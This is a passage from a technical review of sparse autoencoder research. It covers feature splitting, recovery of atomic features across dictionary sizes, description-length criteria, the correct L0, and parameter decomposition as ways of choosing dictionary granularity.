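An atom is recovered when one latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and fires on nearly the same inputs. The constant C depends on how close the match has to be, but not on m or M. The dictionary's error only has to be within a constant factor of the lowest error that a well-separated dictionary of its size can reach with K active latents.

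As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the list of guaranteed atoms gets longer. Two dictionaries of different sizes can therefore differ in many latents and still share the common atoms. One would expect novel latents like those found by stitching.

The proof uses overlaps between groups of atoms. If a dictionary reconstructs inputs that contain "tree" and "pavement" well, some of its latents must span nearly the same plane as those two atoms. The same holds for "tree" and "river". The two planes share only the "tree" direction, so one latent must lie close to it. This argument requires inputs with a tree and no pavement, and the theorem assumes that each atom sometimes occurs without any given other atom.

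The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the ith most common atom is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the number of guaranteed atoms grows with dictionary size m as m^(1−1/α). With α = 2, a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed to recover only 10 times as many atoms, and the guarantee doesn't constrain its other latents. Under Zipf's law, where α = 1, the guarantee covers almost no atoms unless the dictionary is nearly as large as the whole set, because the many rare atoms together occur too often.

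SAEs did much better than this in simulations. Peng and colleagues generated data from 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight active on each input and α = 1.6, and trained TopK SAEs that also had eight active latents. On average, 94–96% of the latents in a smaller SAE had a correlation of at least 0.8 with a latent in every larger one. This is roughly the agreement we should expect if atoms exist and L0 is right.

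### Pets, cats and dogs

Theorems about independent atoms don't explain splitting, which mostly involves general and specific concepts. Peng and colleagues illustrate their explanation with three atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog". A text about a cat activates "pet" and "cat", and a text about a dog activates "pet" and "dog". If the directions are perpendicular, the two texts are equally common and every strength is 1, the best dictionaries are:

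| Latents | Directions | Active per text | Squared error | Does one latent fire on both texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2·pet + cat + dog)/√6 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 3 | pet, cat and dog | 2 | 0 | Yes |

In this account, a molecule is a direction that mixes several atoms. A small dictionary has one molecule for the whole family, a medium one has a molecule for each parent-child pair, and a large one has the atoms. The general latent therefore disappears at medium sizes and comes back at large ones, even though the "pet" direction is present throughout.

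Two latents already reconstruct both texts in the table exactly, with fewer active at a time, so the table doesn't show why training would take the last step. Three specific latents were likewise enough for the punctuation marks. The third latent becomes useful when strengths vary. Suppose one text has "pet" at strength 1 and "cat" at strength 0.5. The (pet + cat) latent can only add equal amounts of each, and the closest fit, 0.75 of both, leaves a squared error of 0.125. Separate latents for "pet" and "cat" leave no error if both can be active. Too strict a limit on active latents can therefore keep a dictionary in the molecular stage even when it has room for the atoms.

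The theorem for hierarchies assumes this kind of variation. Each family has a parent and two children, exactly one child accompanies the parent, and the strengths vary freely. If a family is common enough, the dictionary has three latents that fire on nearly the same inputs as the family's three atoms. The frequency threshold has the same form as before, but T is now the total frequency of all families beyond the m/3 most common, since each family needs three latents.

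For hierarchies, the theorem does not promise to recover directions. If z_p and z_c are the strengths of a parent and child with directions p and c, then for any λ

z_p p + z_c c = (z_p + λz_c)p + z_c(c − λp)

so one can change the child's direction and adjust the parent's strength without affecting the reconstruction. With a positive λ, both latents still fire on the same inputs as before. A negative λ would be absorption. The theorem rules this out because the child is sometimes much stronger than the parent, and the parent's latent would then need a negative strength.

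A dictionary with a fourth latent could also lose the parent by having two near-copies of "pet", one that fires on cats and one that fires on dogs. It would reconstruct every text just as well with two active latents, but no latent would fire on all pets. The separation condition excludes near-copies, but the usual SAE training loss does not.

### Latents that persist in every larger dictionary

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a whole text into a single vector, mainly for search. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million such vectors, with nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. The number of active latents, k, was 32 for dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 64 for the next three sizes and 128 for the two largest.

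They call a latent persistent if it has a match in every larger dictionary. In each comparison, a latent can be matched to only one other, and the decoder cosine has to be at least 0.7. For Gemini, they also compared SAEs of the same size trained from different random starting points:

| Dictionary size | Gemini: matched in another run of the same size | Gemini: persistent | Nemotron: persistent |
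|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The paper's main figure of about 70% is for 4,096 latents, the most favourable of these three sizes. The share of latents that persist is lower at 32,768, but their number still rises, from 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger dictionaries keep replacing the latents of smaller ones.

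Comparing runs shows how much of the disagreement is due to size. At 32,768 latents, only 54.5% have a match in another run of the same size, so requiring a match in both larger dictionaries lowers the share little more than changing the random start does. At 512 latents, almost all have a match in another run of the same size, but only 59.2% have one in both larger dictionaries, so size itself makes a difference there. One would expect this if small dictionaries contain many molecules.

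But a cosine threshold of 0.7 is too lenient to separate persistence from splitting. In the pet example, the single latent for the family has a cosine of 0.87 with the (pet + cat) molecule and 0.82 with the "pet" atom. It would count as persistent at every size, even though no latent in the medium dictionary fires on all pets.

Matching latents by when they fire is a better test. With a threshold of 0.7 on the correlation between activations, 59.7% of Gemini latents and 66.4% of Nemotron latents persist at size 4,096. A rare latent that splits into two equal halves would barely pass, since its correlation with each half would be about 0.71, but one that splits into three equal parts would fail. So around 60% is probably the fairer figure. The simulations gave a much higher figure under a stricter threshold, but every simulated input contained the same number of features, which may not be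 true of real activations.

Persistence also depends on sparsity. When Peng and colleagues retrained the 4,096-latent SAEs with 128 active latents instead of 32, persistence fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron.

The theory predicts that the common latents are the ones that persist, and mostly they are. For dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent fires more often than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. But this would also happen if rare latents were harder to learn from limited data, so this pattern doesn't favour atoms over other explanations.

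A comparison with k-means, which sorts texts into a fixed number of groups, is more informative. Adding groups in k-means necessarily makes the groups smaller, whereas larger SAEs kept a similar number of broad latents and added many narrow ones. Peng and colleagues note that the limit on active latents partly determines these curves.

### Different data and different models

If atoms are properties of the model, SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that occur often in both. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five data mixtures, including one from datasets that use Wikipedia and one from datasets that don't. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match. Some pairs of mixtures overlap, which may help explain the higher figures.

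The baseline for comparison was principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. It gave at most 15% matches, with a median of 1%, so the SAEs' agreement is not just a result of the texts being similar. But this baseline is fairly easy to beat, because each principal component depends on all the earlier ones and a small change in the data can rotate many of them.

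An earlier version of the paper, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, also predicted that different embedding models share features. Directions in two models are not comparable, but one can check whether latents fire on the same texts. At a correlation threshold of 0.7, the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries have about 11,000 matching pairs, or 8% of their latents. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the count to 27,000, or 21%. The pairs include latents for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and half-angle identities in trigonometry.

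Two models trained on human writing could both learn to recognise trade tariffs without having all the same features. The overlap shows that many latents are not accidents of one training run, which is weaker than the claim about atoms.

### A parent that comes back

The prediction that most clearly separates this theory from ordinary accounts of splitting is that lost parents return. To test it, Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known labels:

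- the first one or two letters of 200,000 English words
- the country and continent of 69,182 places
- the classification of 123,495 species, from kingdom to genus

For each category, they chose the single latent that best identified it on part of the data and scored that latent on the rest. Average scores were highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents for every level of every hierarchy, general categories as well as specific ones. For places, though, they had to embed questions such as "what continent is Lyon in", because no SAE reliably detected the continent from the name alone.

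Words that start with "a" show the whole sequence. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter prefix on which the best "a" latent fires:

| Dictionary size | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the general "a" latent no longer fires on some words that start with "a", much as a latent in the children's-story model misses female words. Separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" cover most of the missing words, and their directions contain some of the "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, the general latent fires on these words again, and latents for the two-letter prefixes exist alongside it.

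However, k, the number of active latents, rises with dictionary size in this example. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. That is plausible, but it means the example is not evidence that a parent returns because the dictionary has grown. The researchers found similar dips for some other letters, but k also rose with dictionary size in those cases.

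The same caution applies to another of their findings. The median cosine between latents for the "a" prefixes fell from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072, as expected if molecules that share the "a" direction had separated into atoms. But k also doubled between these two dictionaries.

If strict sparsity causes splitting, it could explain several earlier results. Leask and colleagues, for example, kept L0 roughly constant as their GPT-2 dictionaries grew. The San Francisco latents that cluster together in Claude 3 Sonnet could be molecules that share an atom for the area, and Peng and colleagues predict that those SAEs had too high a sparsity penalty. Someone with access to the model could test this by lowering the penalty and checking whether the directions in the cluster move apart.

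A search that used no labels also found hierarchies in the largest Gemini dictionary. It turned up 114,762 pairs in which a broad latent fires in at least about 70% of the cases where a narrower one does, so some broad latents could still fail to fire in up to about 30% of those cases. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

### From embeddings to a language model's activations

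All these tests used embeddings, whereas most of the evidence for splitting comes from the residual stream, the activations that pass between a language model's layers. An embedding summarises a whole text, while a residual-stream vector helps predict the next token, so their features could be organised differently. Peng and colleagues call residual streams a natural next step, and the eight GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues would be one place to start.

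Related evidence comes from SAEs of a fixed size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2's residual stream, identical except for the random starting point. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents appeared in nearly every run, a smaller number appeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

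Removing stable latents also damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This fits the idea that SAEs reliably find a fixed core of features, along with others that vary from run to run.

The unstable latents in different runs still occupied much the same region of activation space, so they are not just noise. This region had fewer effective dimensions than that of the stable latents, and different SAEs divided it differently. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues packed true features into a low-dimensional region, and SAEs again recovered the region but not the individual features. A network could therefore have definite features that no amount of retraining would single out. Features packed together like this probably violate the separation condition, so the atomic theory would not guarantee their recovery.

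Some instability comes from too little training. On Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close at 5 million. Lim and colleagues found that the stable share, leaving out latents that reappeared in only some runs, rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at one billion.

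More data alone can't settle the question. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data eventually learn the same latents, but they have to assume that all the best dictionaries contain the same set, which is close to the point in dispute.

Allowing more active latents does not always improve stability either. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, whose activations have 512 dimensions. With 64 active latents, 64% of the latents were stable across three runs. This fell to 56% with 128 active latents and 3% with 256. At 256, most latents hardly ever fired, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

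### Using the largest dictionary as the atoms

To show molecules in real SAEs, Peng and colleagues had to decide what the atoms were. They used the latents of the largest Gemini dictionary. One latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary, for example, fires on several kinds of "transform". Its direction is approximately

0.68 × the word "transform" + 0.20 × the Transformers franchise + 0.17 × change + 0.16 × electrical transformers + 0.06 × geometric transformations

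plus 12 smaller or negative terms. The large dictionary's latents are also more specific in when they fire. A question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons activates the mixed latent and the one for the franchise, but hardly activates the other four.

This reverses the meta-SAE result, in which latents from smaller dictionaries served as parts for those of a large one. If directions overlap, both decompositions can work, so neither alone can show which dictionary contains the parts. We need the evidence from persistence and from when latents fire to decide that.

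That evidence doesn't cover the latents in the largest dictionary, because there is no larger one in which to check whether they persist. A dictionary with a million latents might split "electrical transformers" again. Peng and colleagues call the latents proxies and say there is no guarantee that they are atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) observes that real language models have no agreed inventory of true features to check the latents against.

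### Can atoms form a circle?

Continuous features are a difficulty for a theory in which every feature has its own direction. Peng and colleagues reply that a curve in activation space can arise from ordinary latents that tend to fire together. They embedded the 366 dates of the year and recorded how strongly 12 latents for the months fired in the largest Gemini dictionary, ignoring the latents' directions. These 12 activations reproduced a curved arrangement of the dates like the one in the full embeddings. The activations of eight colour latents did the same for 374 colour codes. The colour latents also responded to matching paintings, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

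This shows that finding a circle doesn't refute the atomic theory, but it doesn't show that the 12 latents are atoms. Latents that tile the circle would look the same, with neighbours overlapping and their activations together giving the position. The researchers also picked the latents by inspection. The boundaries between months at least correspond to units that people use, but colours have no such obvious boundaries, and a larger dictionary might use 16 latents where this one uses eight.

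A useful test would be to follow these groups across dictionary sizes. If the calendar group always had 12 latents in the same places, that would favour atoms, but if the number of latents kept growing, or the boundaries moved from run to run, that would favour tiling.

A true circle also violates the recovery principle's assumption that the strengths of active atoms vary freely, because knowing one coordinate of a point on a circle almost determines the other. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a stable set of latents for a circle, even if the postulate can accommodate one.

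### How endless splitting and convergence can both be true

Dorrell shows that with enough latents, an optimal dictionary can have one for every data point. Peng and colleagues show that growing dictionaries recover a fixed list. Both results are correct, but they make different assumptions:

| | One latent per data point | Recovery of atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Any finite set of points | Sums of K atoms in freely varying proportions |
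| Directions | Any, including nearly parallel ones | Well separated |
| Sparsity | A penalty on the total strength | A fixed limit of K active latents |
| Dictionary size | Large enough for every data point | Smaller than the number of atoms |

Finite data matters because a dictionary only has to fit the points it was given. Even if activations are sums of K atoms, N latents can describe a sample of N points exactly, with one active per point. By the uniqueness theorem, no finite dictionary can describe all possible inputs with fewer than K active latents. The one-latent description doesn't contradict this, because a new mixture of the same atoms would need a new latent.

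The separation condition rules out such a dictionary more directly. It requires the cosine between any two latents to be at most 1 − γ², which is 0.75 if γ is 0.5. In such a dictionary, two data points with nearly the same mixture of atoms would need latents with a cosine close to 1. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether real SAEs learn dictionaries that satisfy conditions of this kind.

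According to the theorem for hierarchies, large dictionaries recover both parent and child, whereas Dorrell found that latents for "dog" and "labrador" can't both be stable. The form of the sparsity limit explains this conflict, because the instability comes from the L1 penalty. Under a limit on the number of active latents, moving a little of the "dog" direction into the "labrador" latent has no benefit, because both latents are still active.

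A limit on the number of active latents removes the pressure to fuse atoms only if it is set correctly. If every input contains exactly K atoms and K latents may be active, fusing "blue" with "square" frees a slot, but no atom is left to fill it. If fewer than K latents may be active, the freed slot can represent an atom that would otherwise be left out, so fusing is useful again. Chanin and colleagues also saw absorption with BatchTopK, where an inactive parent latent frees a slot for another input.

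Actual SAEs lie between the two sets of assumptions. The largest that Peng and colleagues trained have about one latent for every 700 texts, far fewer than one per data point. They also have a fixed limit on active latents, but nothing in their training keeps directions apart, and real inputs presumably differ in how many features they contain.

Neither theorem describes what a TopK SAE does when it has more latents than the network has atoms. It might leave the extra latents unused, or it might use them for fused combinations and near-copies. Nobody knows how many atoms there would be, so persistence up to 131,072 latents can't show whether splitting would resume in a dictionary with more latents than atoms.

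## Whether anything fixes the right dictionary size

Even if growing dictionaries converge on a fixed set of atoms, nobody knows how many atoms there are, so that number can't be used to choose a dictionary size. Researchers have therefore looked for other criteria that could determine the size or at least narrow the choice.

### The shortest description

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat an SAE as a code for sending a network's activations to someone else. The sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activation vector. If each strength takes B bits and the dictionary has m latents, a message takes at most about

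L0 × (B + log₂ m)

bits. The log₂ m bits identify an active latent, so they cost more in a larger dictionary. The receiver also needs the decoder, but sending it once adds little if there are many activations to send. For 25,000 latents on GPT-2 small, at 8 bits per number, it comes to about half a bit per token over 300 million tokens.

The criterion is to fix a tolerance for the reconstruction error and choose the SAE with the shortest messages among those that meet it. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents for the same error, but each doubling adds one bit for every active latent. With 25,000 latents and 7 bits per strength, each active latent takes about 21.6 bits to encode. Doubling the dictionary therefore shortens the messages only if L0 falls by more than 4.4%.

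Suppose that three dictionaries reach the same error with these invented values of L0:

| Latents | L0 | Bits per message, 7 bits per strength | Bits per message, 3 bits per strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 60 | 1,140 | 900 |
| 65,536 | 48 | 1,104 | 912 |
| 1,048,576 | 45 | 1,215 | 1,035 |

Sparsity alone would favour the largest dictionary. Description length favours the middle one when each strength is stored at 7 bits and the smallest at 3 bits. The precision is partly constrained, because Ayonrinde and colleagues lower it until the error would exceed a tolerance, but the researcher chooses that tolerance.

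For a public GPT-2 small SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376. A dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text would take about 2,006 bits, even though only one latent is active at a time. (The published figure is 13,993, which seems to come from multiplying B by log₂ m instead of adding them.) The comparison slightly favours the SAE, because it loses some information and the alternatives lose none. Even so, description length penalises giving every data point its own latent, which the L1 penalty encourages.

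Ayonrinde and colleagues report a full selection only on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. They compared SAEs that all reached the same error on test images. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones with a low L0 learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. Dictionaries between these extremes gave the shortest descriptions, and their latents were longer strokes that several digits share. Strokes are a sensible way to divide up digits, but the experiment doesn't show that the same criterion would pick out the features of a language model. Bricken and colleagues had found that a similar measure "bounced" at the correct dictionary size on artificial data but was a poor guide for their language model.

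### Which code to use

Description length can also be used to judge individual splits. Suppose that two features are each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents that never fire together: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both. The three-latent version always has a lower L0. Counting only the bits that say whether each latent is active gives:

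| How often both features occur | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 8% of inputs (strongly correlated) | 0.94 bits | 0.69 bits |

So description length keeps independent features apart, where sparsity would fuse them, but it still fuses features that usually occur together.

This preference depends on encoding each latent separately. The two dictionaries carry exactly the same information here, so a code that exploited the relations between latents could give both the same description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues want separate codes so that people can understand each latent without considering all the others. That requirement is reasonable, but it reflects the needs of people interpreting the latents rather than a property of the network.

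When features form a hierarchy, the result depends on how the latents are coded. Suppose that 10% of texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. If each latent is coded separately, latents for "animal" and "bird" take 0.76 bits, while latents for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.57, so the criterion favours absorption. But a code can also record whether there is an animal and then, only if there is one, whether it is a bird. The "animal" and "bird" pair then takes slightly fewer bits than the absorbed pair. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest building SAEs around such codes, which would mean choosing the form of the hierarchy before measuring which dictionary gives the shortest description.

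### When L0 is too low

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value, which would leave researchers with one fewer setting to choose. That value is the average number of features actually present on an input. An SAE limited to fewer active latents than this mixes correlated features together, even if its dictionary has room for all of them.

The cause resembles feature hedging, except that the missing latent exists but is not allowed to fire. Suppose that "blue" occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with "square" on another 40%, always with strength 1, and that only one latent may be active. If each feature has its own clean latent, the SAE misses one feature whenever both occur, and the average squared error is 0.4. Tilting the "blue" latent towards "square", so that it is three parts "blue" to two parts "square", reduces the error to 0.15.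 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove, for a simplified SAE with perpendicular features, that the clean dictionary is not even a local optimum if some inputs contain more features than the SAE may use.

They first tested this on five artificial features, with an average of two present per input. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. At an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each included some of the first feature's direction, even though training had started from the correct dictionary. When the correlation was negative, these latents included a negative amount of that direction, and when there was no correlation, there was no mixing.

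A larger test used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. At 18, many were still correct, though others mixed features. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 during training gave the right features, but when L0 started too low, many latents stayed wrong even after it reached 11.

At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary also reconstructed better than a dictionary that contained exactly the right directions, with a squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. Choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction error at a low L0 can therefore mean rejecting the correct one.

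### A test for the correct L0

In a language model, the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average similarity between decoder directions:

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

If many latents contain part of the same correlated feature, their directions become more similar and c rises. In the toy models, c was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. In both models, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Scores on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks peaked near the same point, which gives the measure some independent support. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, so the dictionaries researchers usually study may be too sparse.

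Above 200, the evidence is less clear. The curve for Llama has a distinct minimum, but one for Gemma is nearly flat over a long range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think c is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum. On another layer of Gemma, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. If so, no single setting is right for the whole dictionary. The measure could also give wrong results if a network gives related features similar directions, because the argument for it depends on the true directions being perpendicular or nearly so.

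Adjusting L0 automatically would remove more of the researcher's discretion. In the toy model, JumpReLU SAEs, which learn their firing thresholds, came close to the correct L0 across a wide range of penalty weights without further adjustment. A procedure that lowers c during training also worked well there but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

None of this fixes the dictionary size, because the correct L0 depends on the dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50 artificial features, c was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features present in an input. Even at that L0, the latents included some of the features the dictionary had no room for. A researcher can therefore look for the right L0 at each dictionary size, but still has to choose between the sizes.

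It is hard to use description length to choose a dictionary size after finding the best L0 for each width. The method compares SAEs with the same reconstruction error, and SAEs of different widths will generally have different errors when each is at its best L0.

The connection between width and L0 also supports Peng and colleagues' suspicion that excessive sparsity causes some of the apparent effects of dictionary size. L0 hardly changed across Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, so if the correct L0 rises with width, the larger dictionaries were further below it than the smaller ones.

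### Sizes that suit different tasks

A more direct approach is to use whichever dictionary works best. In their appendix, Leask and colleagues tested their eight GPT-2 dictionaries on two kinds of task.

Sparse probing trains simple classifiers to predict a property of a text, such as the sentiment of an Amazon review or the language of a passage, from a small set of latents. In tests on eight datasets, using either one latent or 50, accuracy did not simply rise or fall with dictionary size, and the pattern differed between datasets.

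The other task was concept removal, tested much as in the comparison of Matryoshka SAEs. Switching off the latents for one class, here up to 50, should damage only that class's classifier. Scores on the two datasets generally fell as the dictionary grew, though not at every step. This could be because larger dictionaries spread a class over more latents, but the nearly constant L0 might also contribute.

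These results support choosing a size for each task, but the best size also depends on the type of SAE. In Bussmann and colleagues' tests on Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs kept performing well at sizes where other SAEs got worse. A good score on a task also doesn't show that a dictionary contains the network's features. Shi and colleagues distinguish evidence that a description predicts when a latent fires from evidence that the network uses what the latent represents, and a classifier needs only the first kind.

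In practice, researchers often choose a size by inspection. *Med-SegLens*, which compares medical-imaging networks, uses dictionaries 16 times as wide as the activations; smaller ones gave broad latents, and larger ones split them. That is a reasonable compromise for the comparison, but someone looking for a rare abnormality might prefer a larger dictionary.

### Splitting up the weights instead

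Training an SAE to preserve the network's output instead of its activations ties the latents more closely to what the network uses, but the researcher still has to choose the width. Parameter decomposition splits up the network's weights, which do the computing, instead of its activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for simple components that add up to the original weights, only a few of which are needed on any one input. Their method recovered known mechanisms in toy models but was sensitive to its settings, including the number of active components. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced a more robust version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*.

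Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They require that the network's output stay the same when they remove any combination of the components that an input doesn't need. This discourages splitting one general mechanism into, say, ten narrow components that each handle a different kind of input. On any input, nine of them would count as unneeded, so the output should be the same with or without them. But all ten do much the same thing, so leaving several on would make the result too large.

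When they varied the number of available components from half to four times that of their main decomposition, the number in use stayed at 6,500–7,000. They also trained transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate what a layer computes, and there the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. Their decomposition method is the clearest case so far of one whose granularity is not determined by the size the researcher sets.

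The method still has settings that could affect granularity. Researchers choose the weights of the five terms in the training objective, and a plateau may have a different height under different weights. Bushnaq and colleagues are also not confident that their measures of simplicity are the best ones. An optional step groups small components into larger ones, with a setting that trades the number of components against their complexity. The requirement about removal also holds only approximately. A short search for harmful combinations found ones that changed the output moderately, but a longer search found ones that changed it drastically.

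### Is there a right size to find?

Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, whether that is detecting a concept, removing it or steering the model. They leave open whether canonical units exist and encourage others to look for them with different methods, so this pragmatic use of SAEs doesn't require giving up on a canonical set.

In the post *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) doubts that a finite list of features is the right way to describe a network. If that doubt is justified, there may be no complete dictionary of any size. For instance, a network might tend to write short replies because of many small influences throughout its weights, without any direction that stands for brevity. An SAE could still find useful directions in such a network, but even a full list of them would leave out some of what the network does.

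Bushnaq and colleagues also leave open whether networks other than toy models have true mechanisms. They regard components with all the properties they want as strong candidates for those mechanisms, provided one accepts that the mechanisms exist.

Another view is that several levels of description are equally real. A network may represent both punctuation in general and commas in particular, and later layers may use both. A canonical set could then include both, as Peng and colleagues' atoms include "pet" and "cat". But if "San Francisco" and a group of narrower latents are alternative ways to divide up the same activations, and each explains the network's behaviour equally well, then no single set is canonical.

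Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a single parameter decomposition could provide descriptions of several lengths, from a rough one that uses only the most important components to one that restores the network's full performance. The researcher would still choose how much detail to include, but the underlying components would stay the same.

### Does depending on a purpose make the choice arbitrary?

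The choice of dictionary size can depend on the purpose and still be right or wrong. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model represents a chemical that is mentioned once per ten million tokens of its training text. By the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found, a dictionary needs roughly ten million live latents to have an even chance of including one for that chemical. If the auditor uses a dictionary of 10,000 latents and finds none for the chemical, it would be a mistake to conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

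A wide dictionary could be a poor choice for a colleague who wants to switch off every reference to chemistry with one latent, because the general chemistry latent may have split or may no longer fire on the substances that have their own latents. The auditor and the colleague need different dictionaries, but they don't disagree about the network, and each can accept the other's choice as a good one.

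The choice is arbitrary when several options serve the purpose equally well, as with the many equivalent ways to tile a circle. In that case, it would be a mistake to treat the boundaries between the tiles as facts about the network, even if the dictionary is useful.

Most interpretability researchers, whatever their particular interests, want to predict how a network will behave when someone changes its activations. If SAEs of one width gave the best predictions across many behaviours, and this held for different types of SAE, each with a suitable L0, that would be a reason to prefer that width for describing the network itself. Leask and colleagues' results don't show such a width, but they come from one small model, with one type of SAE and an L0 that may have been too low.
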